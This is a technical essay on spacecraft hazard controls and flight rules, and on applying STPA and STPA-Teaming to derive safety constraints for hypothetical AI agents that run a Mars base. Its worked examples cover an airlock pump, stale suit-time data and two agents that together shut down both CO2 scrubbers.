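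Removing an inhibit also has to be visible. For a catastrophic function, NASA generally requires monitoring of two of the three inhibits if the crew, the ground or a computer can remove them. How often they must be checked depends on the "time to effect", the time between losing an inhibit and the hazard occurring. If it exceeds 90 minutes, a check once per orbit can be enough. If a failure demands an immediate response, monitoring has to be in real time. A badly designed monitor can itself defeat the inhibit, or keep showing a safe state after losing its signal.

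### A flight rule and its rationale

Flight rules deal with many of the hazards that design and devices can't fully control. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) defines these rules only as those that the station's partner agencies use "to govern flight operations". The code of conduct in the eCFR, the online edition of the regulations, requires crew members to follow them.

NASA's *Joint Shuttle-ISS Operational Flight Rules Annex* (2006) contains the rules for one shuttle mission, with the reasoning printed beneath them. One rule concerns a laser camera on a boom that the shuttle's robotic arm carried along the hull to inspect the heat tiles. The beam is invisible and could injure the eyes of anyone looking out of a window. The rule sets what the crew must do according to the distance between camera and window:

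| Window | No protection | Protective eyewear | Window shade or cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle side hatch | More than 19.1 m | 10.7 to 19.1 m | Less than 10.7 m |
| Shuttle flight deck | More than 11 m | 6.7 to 11 m | Less than 6.7 m |
| Station laboratory | More than 14.6 m | 8.2 to 14.6 m | Less than 8.2 m |

The distances differ because the side hatch window has no protective coating, while the coatings on the flight deck windows let through 30% of the light or less. The 19.1 metres comes from a hazard report on laser injury. The report assumes that two failures inside the camera have stopped the beam from scanning, so that it shines on one spot, and that a crew member's eye stays in the beam for more than ten seconds. The rationale even specifies the model of sunglasses on which the distances depend. Anyone who later wanted to change the sunglasses or a window could see that the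 rule needed review.

The rule also shows how a safeguard can interfere with another task. A shade protects the crew's eyes, but the crew also needs to look through the window to make sure the boom doesn't hit the shuttle. NASA asked controllers and crew to use "best effort" to respect the distances while keeping the boom in view, rather than setting another numerical limit.

The rule depended on several teams. The arm controllers tracked the distance and the communications controllers watched the scanning. They shared responsibility with the flight surgeon and the flight director for making sure the crew put on the eyewear or covered the window in time. The camera belonged to the shuttle, and some of the people at risk were in the station.

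### From a hazard report to a flight rule

Unlike a valve or a fan, an operational control proposed by a supplier counts as verified once NASA has accepted the relevant procedure, flight rule or training record into a database of operational controls. This confirms that the agreed document exists, but not that anyone will follow it when needed, which is one more reason to prefer hardware controls.

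The 2006 rule for undocking the shuttle requires the station's robotic arm to be in a position that engineers have already analysed, and it cites cause 7, control 5 of a hazard report on operations near the station. The hazard is a collision, and the limit on where the arm may be comes from the fifth control against the seventh listed cause. This limit is a derived constraint in practice, since an auditor can trace it back to the hazard or start from the hazard and reach the limit.

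The undocking rule also covers attitude control, the system that points the station. The station should drift freely during docking, and Morris and Massie list an accidental return to active control as a hazard. After the shuttle leaves, active control has to resume, so NASA ranks the sources of that command: onboard software first, then the station crew, then the ground. If the software hasn't restored control 100 seconds after undocking, the backup sends the command. The crew ranks above the ground in case communication fails. This part of the rule cites a different hazard report, on loss of attitude control.

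The same rule is less strict when the shuttle must leave quickly. For a normal departure, the shuttle waits up to one orbit while controllers turn the station's solar arrays to safe positions. In an expedited departure, it may leave with some arrays out of position, because whatever forced the departure is probably more dangerous than damage to an array. Even then, two arrays at higher risk must be locked outside restricted angles or turned to a specified position. Agent Mars's whitelist, by contrast, allows the same links in an emergency as in normal operations.

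Many flight rules do not address a hazard. One rule in the same annex exists to save propellant. If the shuttle's final approach is expected to slip by an orbit, the shuttle must delay an engine burn instead of hovering near the station. Delaying the burn uses about 68 kilograms of propellant, while hovering on one approach path uses about 1.2 kilograms a minute, so hovering uses more after just under an hour.

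NASA marks rules that serve as hazard controls with the tag "[HC]". Four of the eight rules in the annex's group on rendezvous and separation have the tag. Flight rules therefore fall between Wang's list and a fully derived set of constraints. Experts write them, usually with reasons, and many but not all control a recorded hazard.

### Who approves a rule and who may waive it

In the shuttle-era process, anyone in the technical community could propose a change by submitting the new wording, the rationale and the reason for the change. The form also asked whether the change would affect crew procedures or the case that a hazard was controlled. A coordinating flight director then arranged the review.

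| Decision | Who approved it in 2006 |
|---|---|
| Changes to rules for all flights | A flight rules control board, chaired by the director of mission operations; the programme managers also signed revised volumes |
| Changes to rules for one flight | The lead flight director; the head of the flight director office, the director of mission operations and the programme managers signed the final annex |
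| Changes during a flight | The flight director and the mission operations director, who then informed the mission management team |

If a rule written for one flight conflicted with a general rule, the flight's rule took precedence as a waiver for that flight only. General rules likely to need such exceptions repeatedly were marked in advance, and an exception to any other general rule had to go to the board.

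NASA also would not change a flight rule tagged as a hazard control until the safety organisation had approved a matching change to the hazard documents. This stopped operations teams from quietly removing an inconvenient rule that a hazard report relied on. A permission list for AI agents would need the same safeguard, particularly if the agents can propose changes to it.

Waiving a flight rule is different from accepting equipment that doesn't meet a safety requirement. Accepting such equipment requires a non-compliance report and a decision by the station programme. How far a crew may override a flight rule or a safety requirement in an emergency is a separate question.

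### Assumptions that weaken without a control room

A relief valve protects a tank no matter who or what commands the pump, so the hazard controls NASA ranks highest mostly carry over to an AI-directed mission. Operational controls carry over less well because they rely on a room full of specialists watching.

A check once per orbit works for the station because controllers on the ground can respond almost at once to what they find. They can't do that for a mission near Mars, so the agents' own speed matters. *ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) reports an experiment aboard the station in which a language model supervised a temperature controller. At first the model responded too slowly for the rapid heating and cooling of low Earth orbit. After its timing was matched to the length of an orbit, the results were better than without the model. This fix was possible because the temperature pattern repeats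 with every orbit. A leak doesn't repeat this way, and if its time to effect is shorter than an agent's response time, the mission needs an automatic device.

Changing a rule in flight took two officials, both on Earth. A Mars crew facing an urgent problem would need either rules that already cover it or the authority to grant its own waiver. Giving that authority to an agent would raise the question of who answers for the decision. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) limits SpaceHMchat, an assistant for spacecraft power systems, to the role of copilot, partly because responsibility in spaceflight can't be transferred to it. An agent could still draft a waiver request and find the hazard reports that the waiver would affect.

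The rulebook also depends on experience that nobody has written down. After a spacewalk in which an astronaut had trouble seeing and breathing, the station programme asked for an independent study of how it handles unexpected threats. Holbrook, Nemeth and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Organizational Resilience in the International Space Station (ISS) Program*, interviewed 17 staff and observed operations including four spacewalks. They found that the programme planned thoroughly for known events, which led some staff to presume that it had identified every risk. When something unplanned happened, the programme relied on its experts' knowledge of the systems, which it risked losing as staff retired or left. The interviews date from before late 2017 and cover one organisation, so they can't show how often the presumption did harm. On an AI-directed mission, agents could be given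 the written rules while the experts who know what those rules don't cover are too far away to help in time.

Even the laser rule contains conflicting distances. It gives the outer limit for the side hatch as both 19.1 metres and 67 feet, but 67 feet is 20.4 metres. For the laboratory window, it converts 14.6 metres to 48 feet in one column and 50 feet in the next. A controller who noticed could use the longer distance and ask for a correction. Software enforcing the rule would need a single number for each limit, so whoever entered the numbers would have to notice the mismatch first.

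## Deriving safety constraints from hazards, step by step

A hazard analysis that looks only for broken parts can miss a correct command sent at the wrong moment, like the one that stopped the fan in the sleeping cabin. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses and hazards and works out how commands, given or withheld, could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for people using the method on real projects, divide it into four steps:

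1. Define the losses and hazards.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who can command what.
3. Find the unsafe control actions.
4. Find the causal scenarios, meaning the ways those actions could come about.

In an invented example, a dust storm has cut solar power at a Mars base, and the power team's AI agent proposes switching off the airlock pump to save the batteries. Two people are outside, a 35-minute walk away, and their suits can keep them alive for another 60 minutes. Bringing them both in through the airlock takes 20 minutes and requires the pump. Once the pump is off, restoring it takes 15 minutes.

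### What fault trees and failure-modes analysis look for

To build a fault tree, an analyst writes an unwanted event, such as "the crew can't get back inside", at the top of a page and works down through its possible causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. The branches end in basic events such as a seized motor or a broken wire. If the basic events are independent and the analyst knows how likely each one is, the analyst can calculate the probability of the top event.

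Failure modes and effects analysis works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the components, the ways each could fail, and what each failure would do to the rest of the system. The airlock pump might have separate entries for a seized motor, a leaking seal and a blocked inlet. The method is thorough about individual parts, but the analyst considers failures one at a time, so it is easy to miss what several would do together.

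In the dust storm, the pump works, the agent's software runs as designed and the command arrives intact, so a table of component failures would not include this case. An analyst could add "someone switches off the pump" to the fault tree, but the tree would give little help in working out when the command is dangerous. The analyst also couldn't assign the event a sensible failure rate, because an agent's decisions don't fail at random as motors do.

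Leveson and Thomas describe a real accident of this kind, the loss of Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground, but the leg sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but it wasn't in the software requirements, so the software treated the signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres up.

Another of their cases resembles the sleeping cabin. When a battery malfunctioned on an airliner in 2013, an environmental control system should have opened valves to clear the smoke. The same malfunction had shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves did not open. A part did fail here, but the smoke stayed aboard because ventilation depended on power.

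### Step 1: losses and hazards

The people with a stake in the mission choose the losses. Two are enough for this example:

- L1: Someone dies or is injured.
- L2: The base becomes uninhabitable.

In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas say each hazard should be a state of the whole system that designers or operators can do something about. "Pump failure" doesn't qualify because it is a possible cause of a hazard, and "dust storm" doesn't because nobody at the base can control the weather. "Two people are outside" doesn't qualify either, because the mission can't do its work without that state, even though it is dangerous. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since it hides the condition the analyst needs to specify. They suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards.

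Two hazards matter in the storm:

- H1: A person in a suit can't get back inside before their suit time runs out. (Leads to L1.)
- H2: The base has too little stored energy to keep life support running. (Leads to L1 and L2.)

Turning each hazard round gives a safety constraint for the whole system:

- SC1: Everyone in a suit must be able to get back inside before their suit time runs out.
- SC2: The base must keep enough stored energy to run life support.

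When the power agent proposes to switch off the pump, it is trying to satisfy SC2. If the analyst had listed only H1, the safest rule would have been never to switch off the pump, and the base might have run out of power even though everyone was safely indoors.

Analysts can also write constraints for when prevention has failed. If someone outside no longer has time to get back, for instance, the base must detect this and have a way to bring them air.

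### Step 2: the control structure

A control structure is a diagram of controllers, the commands they can give and the information that comes back to them. The vertical order shows authority, with the highest controller at the top. Any controller can go in the diagram, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists language-model agents alongside people, teams and ordinary programs. For the base, a simple version has four controllers:

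| Controller | Control actions | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Approves and ends spacewalks; overrides any agent | Reports from all teams |
| Spacewalk team's agent | Tells the people outside when to turn back | Suit time, position, airlock status |
| Power team's agent | Switches circuits on and off, including the pump's | Battery charge, solar output, demand |
| Airlock controller | Runs the pump and valves through a cycle | Pressure, door positions, power to the pump |

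The table already shows a design fault. The power agent can stop the pump but receives no information about the people who depend on it. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the structure often makes such gaps obvious before any detailed analysis.

An arrow in the diagram means only that a controller can send a command. The command may not arrive, or the people outside may decide to finish collecting a sample before they turn back. Incoming information may be unreliable too. Each controller acts on a process model, its picture of the state of the equipment and people it affects. For an AI agent, this includes the readings, records and assumptions it uses to choose an action, any of which may be wrong.

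### Step 3: the four questions

The analyst now takes each control action in turn and asks four questions about it. For "switch off the airlock pump", the answers might be:

| Question | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Could it be hazardous not to give the command? | The power agent leaves the pump on when everyone is inside and the batteries can't support both the pump and life support | H2 |
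| Could it be hazardous to give it? | The power agent switches off the pump when someone outside has too little suit time to wait for a restart | H1 |
| Could it come too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The power agent switches off the pump before the people in the airlock have finished coming in | H1 |
| Could it stop too soon or last too long? | The power agent keeps the pump off until someone outside no longer has time to wait for a restart | H1 |

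Every entry needs a controller, a type of error, a command, a context and a link to a hazard. The context makes the command unsafe, since nobody would build a command that was hazardous in all circumstances. It has to describe the actual state of the base, such as "when the suits have too little time left". If the agent wrongly calculates that they have enough, that is a cause and belongs in step 4.

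Leveson and Thomas say that these four types of unsafe action are provably complete. That guarantee is useful, but it doesn't cover the contexts, which analysts still have to imagine and can overlook. An analyst who had never thought about people waiting inside the airlock would have left the third row of the table blank.

The analyst keeps an entry even when a safeguard exists. If the airlock had a backup hand pump, the analyst would still list all four actions, because the pump might jam and the designers would want the agent to behave safely anyway.

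The same questions apply to the other commands in the structure, such as restarting the pump or recalling the crew. Two teams' commands may also be dangerous only when they coincide, and finding those combinations takes a further search.

### The constraint as an inequality

An unsafe control action becomes a constraint when the analyst states what the controller must do instead. For the second and fourth rows of the table, the constraint needs five quantities, all in minutes:

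- *S*: suit time left, for whichever person has less
- *W*: the walk back to the airlock
- *P*: the time to restore the pump
- *C*: the airlock cycle
- *M*: a margin for slow walking and poor estimates

While anyone is outside, the power agent may switch off the pump, or keep it off, only if

*S* ≥ *W* + *P* + *C* + *M*

Even without a margin, the right-hand side is 35 + 15 + 20 = 70 minutes. The suits have 60, so the base must refuse the action. With a margin of 5 minutes, the crew would need 75.

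The words "or keep it off" are there because *S* falls while the pump is stopped. If the same two people had 180 minutes of suit time, the agent could switch off the pump for at most 105 minutes, and for less if they walked farther away.

This constraint is stricter than it has to be because it adds the restart time to the walking time, which assumes that nobody restarts the pump until the crew reach the door. If someone restarted it when the crew turned for home, the 15-minute restart would happen during the walk, and they could be inside in 35 + 20 = 55 minutes. The margin brings this to exactly 60 minutes, so a looser constraint would allow the action. But the crew's lives would then depend on the restart command being sent on time and reaching the pump, and on there being enough power to start it. STPA is a worst-case method, which favours adding the two times. The analyst should record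 which version they chose and why.

The crew must start back now, regardless of the power agent's request. Even with the pump running, they need 35 + 20 + 5 = 60 minutes, which is all they have. The spacewalk team's agent therefore needs its own constraint, which is to recall the crew before *S* falls below *W* + *C* + *M*.

An auditor should be able to follow the pump constraint back to the harm it prevents:

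| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Constraint on the power agent | Switch off the pump, or keep it off, only if *S* ≥ *W* + *P* + *C* + *M* |
| Unsafe control action | The agent switches off the pump, or keeps it off, when someone outside can't wait for a restart |
| System constraint SC1 | Everyone in a suit must be able to get back inside in time |
| Hazard H1 | A person in a suit can't get back inside in time |
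| Loss L1 | Someone dies or is injured |

The record should also include the source of each number. In *Safety-Driven Model-Based System Engineering Methodology Part I*, Herring, Owens and colleagues (2007) argue that a changed assumption should trigger a new safety analysis. They add that traditional safety documents may list assumptions but rarely link them to the parts of the design that rely on them. If dust wore down the seals and the airlock cycle lengthened from 20 minutes to 25, an engineer at the base would need to find every limit calculated with the old figure.

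### Step 4: how a stale reading leads to the same action

Suppose the designers have closed the gap in the control structure, so the power agent now receives suit data and applies the inequality. Its latest reading shows 80 minutes of suit time. Since 80 is more than 75, it switches off the pump. But the reading is 20 minutes old, so the suits have only 60 minutes left. The agent has taken the same unsafe action as before, even though the sensor was accurate and the formula was correct.

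Leveson and Thomas list four ways a process model can go wrong. The controller may receive false information, misread true information, receive information too late or not at all, or need information that the design never provides. The power agent had the fourth problem until the designers sent it suit data. Now its information is late, possibly because the agent itself switched off a radio relay earlier in the storm to save energy.

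The obvious repair is to subtract the age of the reading. If *S*₀ is the last reported suit time and *a* is the number of minutes since the suit measured it, the test becomes

*S*₀ − *a* ≥ *W* + *P* + *C* + *M*

With the stale reading, the left-hand side is 80 − 20 = 60, and the agent has to leave the pump on. The clock must start when the suit takes the measurement, not when the agent receives it, or a delayed message would look fresh.

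Subtraction alone isn't enough, because it assumes that the suits use a minute of suit time every minute. If hard work doubled the rate, they would lose 2*a*, and the corrected figure would still be *a* minutes too high. A reading five minutes old could then use up the entire margin. The base therefore needs a separate limit on data age, perhaps

*a* ≤ 2

which leaves at least three minutes of the margin for a slow walk. Beyond the limit, the agent must treat the suit time as unknown and leave the pump on, or restart it if it is already off. The crew's position needs a similar limit, since *W* grows if they keep walking away from the base.

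Spacecraft engineers have used this approach. *Application of a Safety-Driven Design Methodology to an Outer Planet Exploration Mission* (Owens, Herring and colleagues, 2008) sets a maximum time between safety-critical readings. When a reading is older than this limit, the control software marks it obsolete, and the state that depends on it may change to "Unknown".

Stale data is only one causal scenario. The agent might also follow a flawed procedure, such as a list of non-essential loads written for nights when nobody goes out. It might obey another controller's order to cut power use at once. Or the agent might act correctly and the equipment might not respond. For example, it could send the restart command on time when the batteries are too weak to start the pump. The 15 minutes in the inequality would then no longer apply, so the analyst needs another constraint: before switching off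 the pump, the base must set aside enough energy to restart it and run one full cycle.

### The Japanese cargo ship

The HTV was an uncrewed Japanese ship that carried supplies to the International Space Station. It stopped ten metres below the station, where the crew disabled its thrusters and caught it with the robotic arm. If the thrusters had stayed active, the ship might have treated the arm's touch as a disturbance and fired them to correct its attitude. But with them disabled, the ship could drift into the station, so the flight rules gave the crew 99 seconds to catch it. If they took longer, or if the ship left the zone where the arm could safely catch it, they had to reactivate the thrusters.

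Engineers had analysed the HTV with fault trees, under NASA's safety requirements, before its first flight in 2009. In *Modeling and Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues reanalysed the capture phase with STPA. They asked the four questions about each command and identified eight kinds of hazardous behaviour. They then worked out in detail the causes of one of these, in which the ship drifts out of the capture zone and the crew reactivate it too late or not at all.

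Both methods found failed parts on the station and the ship, a missing or corrupted command, a push from the robotic arm, and a change in the ship's position while the crew were acting. The STPA analysis also found causes that were absent from the fault tree:

- crew mistakes, and a crew's wrong belief about the state of the ship
- a delayed command, or radio interference with it
- missing, late or wrong information about the ship's position or flight mode, or a faulty video picture
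- a wrong instruction from the ground

Several of these resemble the stale suit reading. If the video froze, for example, the crew might think the ship was still in position after it had drifted away. Controllers in Japan, working from delayed data, might tell the crew to catch the ship when they should be aborting.

Ishimatsu and colleagues write that the HTV's design and operating procedures already controlled the additional causes, though they say in their conclusion that this still needed confirming. They found a gap in the written analysis, which doesn't show that the HTV was dangerous. The gap mattered because new operators were about to join, and later modifications could have removed a protection whose purpose nobody had recorded.

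The comparison is also limited because it covers only one of the eight behaviours and because Leveson, who developed the accident model behind STPA, took part in it. Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues later reported the same overall result in *Hazard Analysis of Complex Spacecraft Using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2014): STPA found everything in the fault tree and further causes.

### An antenna for an outer planet

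Owens and colleagues used STPA much earlier in the design process, on a hypothetical spacecraft that would study an icy moon of an outer planet. They concentrated on its main antenna, which sits on a folding boom with three joints. The mission could lose its data if the antenna failed to point correctly, and a collision between the boom and the spacecraft could end the mission and scatter debris in orbit.

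They used these hazards to derive a constraint that the moving antenna and its radio beam must keep a minimum distance from the rest of the spacecraft. They enforced it with a "roll-pitch mask", an imaginary surface around the permitted movements. The controller rejects any command that would take the antenna, boom or beam through this surface. The mask's shape depends partly on the positions of other moving parts, which their own controllers report, so permission to move the antenna depends on the state of other subsystems, just as permission to stop the pump depends on the state of the suits.

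The analysis also helped Owens and colleagues choose between five designs for the joints. In one of the designs they compared most closely, springs unfolded the shoulder and elbow. Two locks had to release at nearly the same moment, or the antenna might hit the spacecraft. The joint motors also needed uninterrupted power from deployment to the end of the mission. They chose another design, in which the joints could lock again if power was lost. Its most relevant fault was a joint that wouldn't turn when needed, which could result in lost data but wouldn't cause a collision.

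There was no earlier hazard analysis of this invented mission to compare with, so the study can't show that STPA found something another method had missed. The benefit was that the team could reject collision-prone designs while they were still on paper, whereas the HTV analysts could only check a ship that had already flown. Designers of an AI-directed mission could use the method in the same way to decide which switches an agent should be able to reach.

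### Purdue's database of hazardous states

Kitching, Mattingly and colleagues at Purdue University apply related ideas to a whole habitat in *Resilient Space Habitat Design Using Safety Controls*. They model a Mars base as being in a nominal, hazardous or accident state. A trigger, such as a meteoroid strike, moves the base from one state to another. A safety control is anything in the design or operation that keeps the base in a nominal state, stops it from getting worse or brings it back.

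The analysis began with 19 disruptions and traced how each could spread from one system to the next. This produced a network of 180 hazardous states, stored in a database that links states and triggers to possible safety controls. Wind-blown dust alone could lead to 66 of these states: 25 in subsystems, 15 in whole systems and 26 that directly affect living conditions.

One path starts with dust on the outdoor temperature sensors and ends with too little oxygen in the habitat. The database lists controls at several points along it. Cleaning the sensors, or using sensors that work through dust, would return the base to normal. Backup sensors would only stop the problem from spreading. If oxygen did run low, the crew could put on masks, light oxygen candles or evacuate. A team looking only at temperature sensors would have had little reason to consider oxygen masks.

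Kitching and colleagues add a way to store the links, so that an engineer can look up a dust storm and see which systems it may affect. They don't compare their results with an earlier analysis of the same base. The disruptions they list in the paper are physical events such as radiation, earthquakes and extreme cold. An agent's decision to switch off a pump would need its own entry as a trigger, and the four questions are a good way to find such triggers.

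They also left for future work the question of how each safety control might fail. This could matter a great deal in the storm. Evacuation is one of the controls for low oxygen, but the crew may need the airlock to get out and will need it to return. If the power agent has switched off the pump, the database would list an escape route that wasn't available. *Resilient Extra-Terrestrial Habitat Design Using a Control Effectiveness Metric*, a later Purdue thesis, tests a score for how effective safety controls are, using a simulation that, unlike Agent Mars, models the habitat's physics.

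### How large an analysis becomes

A real analysis is far larger than the pump example, which has one command, four unsafe actions and a handful of constraints. Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues studied electric aircraft that take off vertically, using flights between London and Silverstone as their example (*Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, 2025). They identified 317 unsafe control actions and took only the 110 with the highest priority through step 4, which produced 377 causal factors and 432 requirements. After removing duplicates and ranking the rest, they had 124 high-priority requirements, of which 56 were missing from existing aviation rules, policies or procedures.

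The other 207 unsafe control actions had no causal scenarios, so a problem like the stale suit reading could have gone unnoticed in any of them. A Mars base with an agent for every team might have more commands to analyse than this one air route had. Its analysts would probably face the same choice about where to stop, and they should record which actions they did not finish analysing.

STPA doesn't include a way to rate risks, so Elizebeth and colleagues added one. They scored each unsafe action by the severity of the loss, the controller's place in the hierarchy and expert judgment on matters such as likelihood. They also cite a study of a car's collision-avoidance system in which failure-modes analysis found more component failures than STPA did, which is a reason to use both.

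The lack of a risk rating would matter most if the storm grew worse. The pump constraint rules out one way to save energy, but the agent can look for another circuit to switch off. If none were left, the base could no longer satisfy both SC1 and SC2, and someone would have to decide how much risk to accept for the two people outside and how much for everyone indoors.

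## Finding actions that are safe alone and dangerous together

Analysts using STPA apply its four questions to one control action at a time. On a base with several teams, every action can pass and the actions together can still create a hazard, because the teams share air, power and pipework.

### Two scrubbers and two correct decisions

Suppose a Mars base has two carbon dioxide scrubbers, A and B, and either one can keep up with the crew of four. An analyst finds that switching off A is hazardous when B isn't running, so the power team's agent may switch off A only while B is running. The life support team services the scrubbers, and its agent may shut down B only while A is running.

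At 14:00 the power agent, which needs to save energy, confirms that scrubber B is running. At 14:01 the life-support agent confirms that scrubber A is running. At 14:02 the power agent switches off A and the life-support agent takes B down for a six-hour service, leaving the base with no working scrubber.

Both readings were correct when the agents took them, and neither was more than two minutes old, so a limit on data age like the one for the airlock pump wouldn't have helped. Checking again just before acting would shorten the gap between checking and acting to about a second, but both agents could still check in the same second.

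The crew have some time. Four people who each produce 1 kg of carbon dioxide a day add about 167 grams an hour, or 3.79 moles. In 300 cubic metres of well-mixed air at 20 °C, the ideal gas law gives the rise in pressure:

*nRT*/*V* = 3.79 × 8.314 × 293 / 300 ≈ 30.8 pascals an hour

That is about 0.23 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) an hour. If the air starts at 2 mmHg and the base's limit is 3 mmHg, the air reaches the limit after about 4 hours 20 minutes.

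The assumption that the air is well mixed matters greatly. In a sealed 5-cubic-metre cabin, one person producing carbon dioxide at the same rate would raise its partial pressure by 1 mmHg in about 17 minutes, though it would take somewhat longer if the person were asleep.

An analyst using ordinary STPA could have found this problem, since "when life support is about to take B down" is a valid context for the power agent's command, but nothing in the four questions prompts anyone to think of it. In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat consider STPA essentially suited to static, single systems and unable to deal with behaviour that emerges when autonomous machines work together. The scrubber example supports a milder criticism, that STPA relies on the analyst to think of such cases unprompted.

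### Nine ways that controllers work together

Before searching for dangerous combinations, an analyst needs to know how the controllers depend on one another. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) identifies nine forms of collaboration, which it calls dynamics. The examples on the right apply them to the invented base.

| Dynamic | What it involves | At the base |
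|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers keep their pictures of the situation consistent | Power and life support agree on which scrubber is running |
| Lateral coordination | Controllers coordinate directly with one another | Life support tells power that B is due for service |
| Mutually closing control loops | One controller acts and another supplies the feedback | Power restarts A; life support confirms that it is removing carbon dioxide |
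| Shared authority | Several controllers may give the same command | Power or life support may switch off A |
| Transfer of authority | One controller hands control to another | Life support takes over A's switch during maintenance |
| Dynamic authority | A controller's powers change with the situation | Power may switch off more equipment in a dust storm |
| Dynamic hierarchy | The controllers change who directs whom | The airlock controller answers to the spacewalk team during a spacewalk and to the commander afterwards |
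| Dynamic membership | Controllers or equipment join or leave | A rover docks, bringing its own agent |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links between controllers appear or disappear | A storm cuts the radio link to a field party |

Kopeikin and colleagues used these dynamics to classify 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, including some in aircraft collision avoidance and drone swarms. In their sample, systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those already flying, though they warn that the sample doesn't represent all systems.

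They also describe a team's structure along seven dimensions, including whether designers developed the controllers together or the controllers first interact in the field. That dimension would need close attention if a base's power agent and life support agent came from different contractors, because each contractor may have tested its agent only against its own assumptions about the other.

### Searching for unsafe combinations

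STPA-Teaming extends STPA to controllers that share work. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin's 2024 doctoral thesis at MIT, makes three changes to STPA. The analyst draws the nine dynamics into the control structure, looks for unsafe combinations as well as single unsafe actions, and searches for causes that arise from the collaboration. An unsafe combination is a set of control actions by two or more controllers that are hazardous together, though each may be safe alone.

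The search covers four kinds of fault in a team's authority. With the scrubbers, they might look like this:

- **Gap:** both scrubbers are off, and each agent leaves it to the other to restart one.
- **Overlap:** both agents use their right to stop a scrubber when only one should.
- **Transfer:** life support finishes with A's switch and hands it back, but neither agent turns A on again.
- **Mismatch:** life support relies on A to clean the air for four people while power limits A to half speed.

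The analyst searches systematically by listing every combination of commands. If two controllers can each give or withhold two commands, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, which Kopeikin and colleagues list one per row. The analyst then checks whether each combination would be hazardous in any context. In the scrubber example, each agent has only one command, so there are four rows. With four people inside, three of the combinations are harmless, but turning both scrubbers off is hazardous, and the separate rules missed it.

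Timing needs its own table because each action has a start and an end, and a hazard may depend on which controller's start or end comes first. For the same two controllers and two commands, there are eight cases in which the first controller acts before the second. In the scrubber example, one of these is "life support starts its service of B before power ends its shutdown of A". This row also covers shutdowns that begin hours apart.

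### How abstraction limits the number of cases

Each additional on-off action doubles the number of combinations, so 22 actions have 2²², or 4,194,304. An analyst working around the clock and spending one minute on each would need about eight years to review them all. This count doesn't include differences in when the actions occur.

Kopeikin limits this growth with an algorithm based on abstraction, or leaving out detail. An analyst can judge many combinations at once from a broad description, then look at the details only where they matter. The algorithm also automates part of the work.

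A small calculation shows where the saving comes from. In the table of 16 rows, the analyst could ignore who gives each command and ask only whether anyone does. That leaves four broader rows:

| What the team does | Detailed rows covered |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives either command | 1 |
| Someone gives only the first | 3 |
| Someone gives only the second | 3 |
| The team gives both | 9 |

The broad row "someone gives only the first command" covers three detailed rows, in which the command comes from the first controller, the second controller, or both. If the analyst can show that a broad row is harmless no matter who acts, they can drop all the detailed rows it covers. If the 22 actions consist of 11 commands that either of two controllers can give, ignoring who acts reduces 4,194,304 rows to 2¹¹, or 2,048.

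The analyst can't stop at that level, however, because ignoring who acts hides overlapping actions. "Someone restarts scrubber A" covers both a single restart and two agents restarting it at once, which might overload the circuit. The analyst therefore has to expand again any row where the number or identity of controllers could matter.

Checking only pairs of actions would take less work. The 22 actions form 231 pairs, and each pair has four combinations, which makes 924 rows. This search would have caught the hazard of stopping both scrubbers. But if the base had three scrubbers and needed only one, the search would miss the hazard of stopping all three, because every pair of shutdowns would look safe.

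### What the aircraft case study added

Kopeikin tried STPA-Teaming on a system in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work as a team, and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed.

In the fourth step of the method, the analyst looks for possible sources of such factors. For each unsafe combination, the analyst first considers how the controllers could have arrived at it and what within each controller might explain it. The analyst then goes through a list of factors that arise from collaboration, such as a handover or a lost link, before looking at other causes. In an ordinary STPA, the analyst also looks for wrong beliefs and missing feedback, but has no such list.

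This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one system. Kopeikin both developed the method and applied it, and a second analysis of any system is likely to find something new. A fairer test would have two independent groups analyze the same system for the same amount of time, one using each method. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, argue that assuring new forms of human-machine teaming needs a body of knowledge built on relevant, reproducible research, and one case study is a small part of that.

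### The joint constraint

The two separate rules for the scrubbers have to become one that binds both teams. While anyone is inside, a controller may stop a scrubber only if:

1. it holds the base's single reservation for scrubber outages
2. measurements show that the other scrubber is removing carbon dioxide
3. *R* + *N* + *M* ≤ (*L* − *p*)/*r*

In the third condition, *R* is the time needed to get the stopped scrubber working again from the worst point in the job, *N* is the time needed to notice that the other scrubber has failed, and *M* is a margin. *L* is the limit on carbon dioxide pressure, *p* is the current carbon dioxide pressure, and *r* is the rate at which it would rise with no scrubber working. The right-hand side is how long the crew would have before reaching the limit if the remaining scrubber broke down.

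At 2 mmHg, the crew would have 4 hours 20 minutes. Allowing 30 minutes to notice the failure and another 30 as a margin leaves 3 hours 20 minutes to restore the stopped scrubber. The power agent's shutdown is well within this limit, because the agent can switch A on again within minutes. Life support's service of B may take too long to reverse. If reassembling B from the worst point in the service would take five hours, the base must refuse the job, even with A working perfectly.

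Life support could wait until the air is cleaner before taking B apart. Starting from 1 mmHg, the crew would have 8 hours 40 minutes, enough for a five-hour reassembly. Life support could also plan the job so that getting B working again would always take less than five hours.

The reservation should record who holds it, which scrubber will be stopped, which one must stay on, and the planned start and end times. In the example, life support's agent might hold it from 14:00 to 20:00. If the power agent asks at 14:02 to switch off A, the base refuses, regardless of B's reading. Someone outside both teams should grant the reservation so that life support can't approve its own job. Software can enforce the reservation with a lock.

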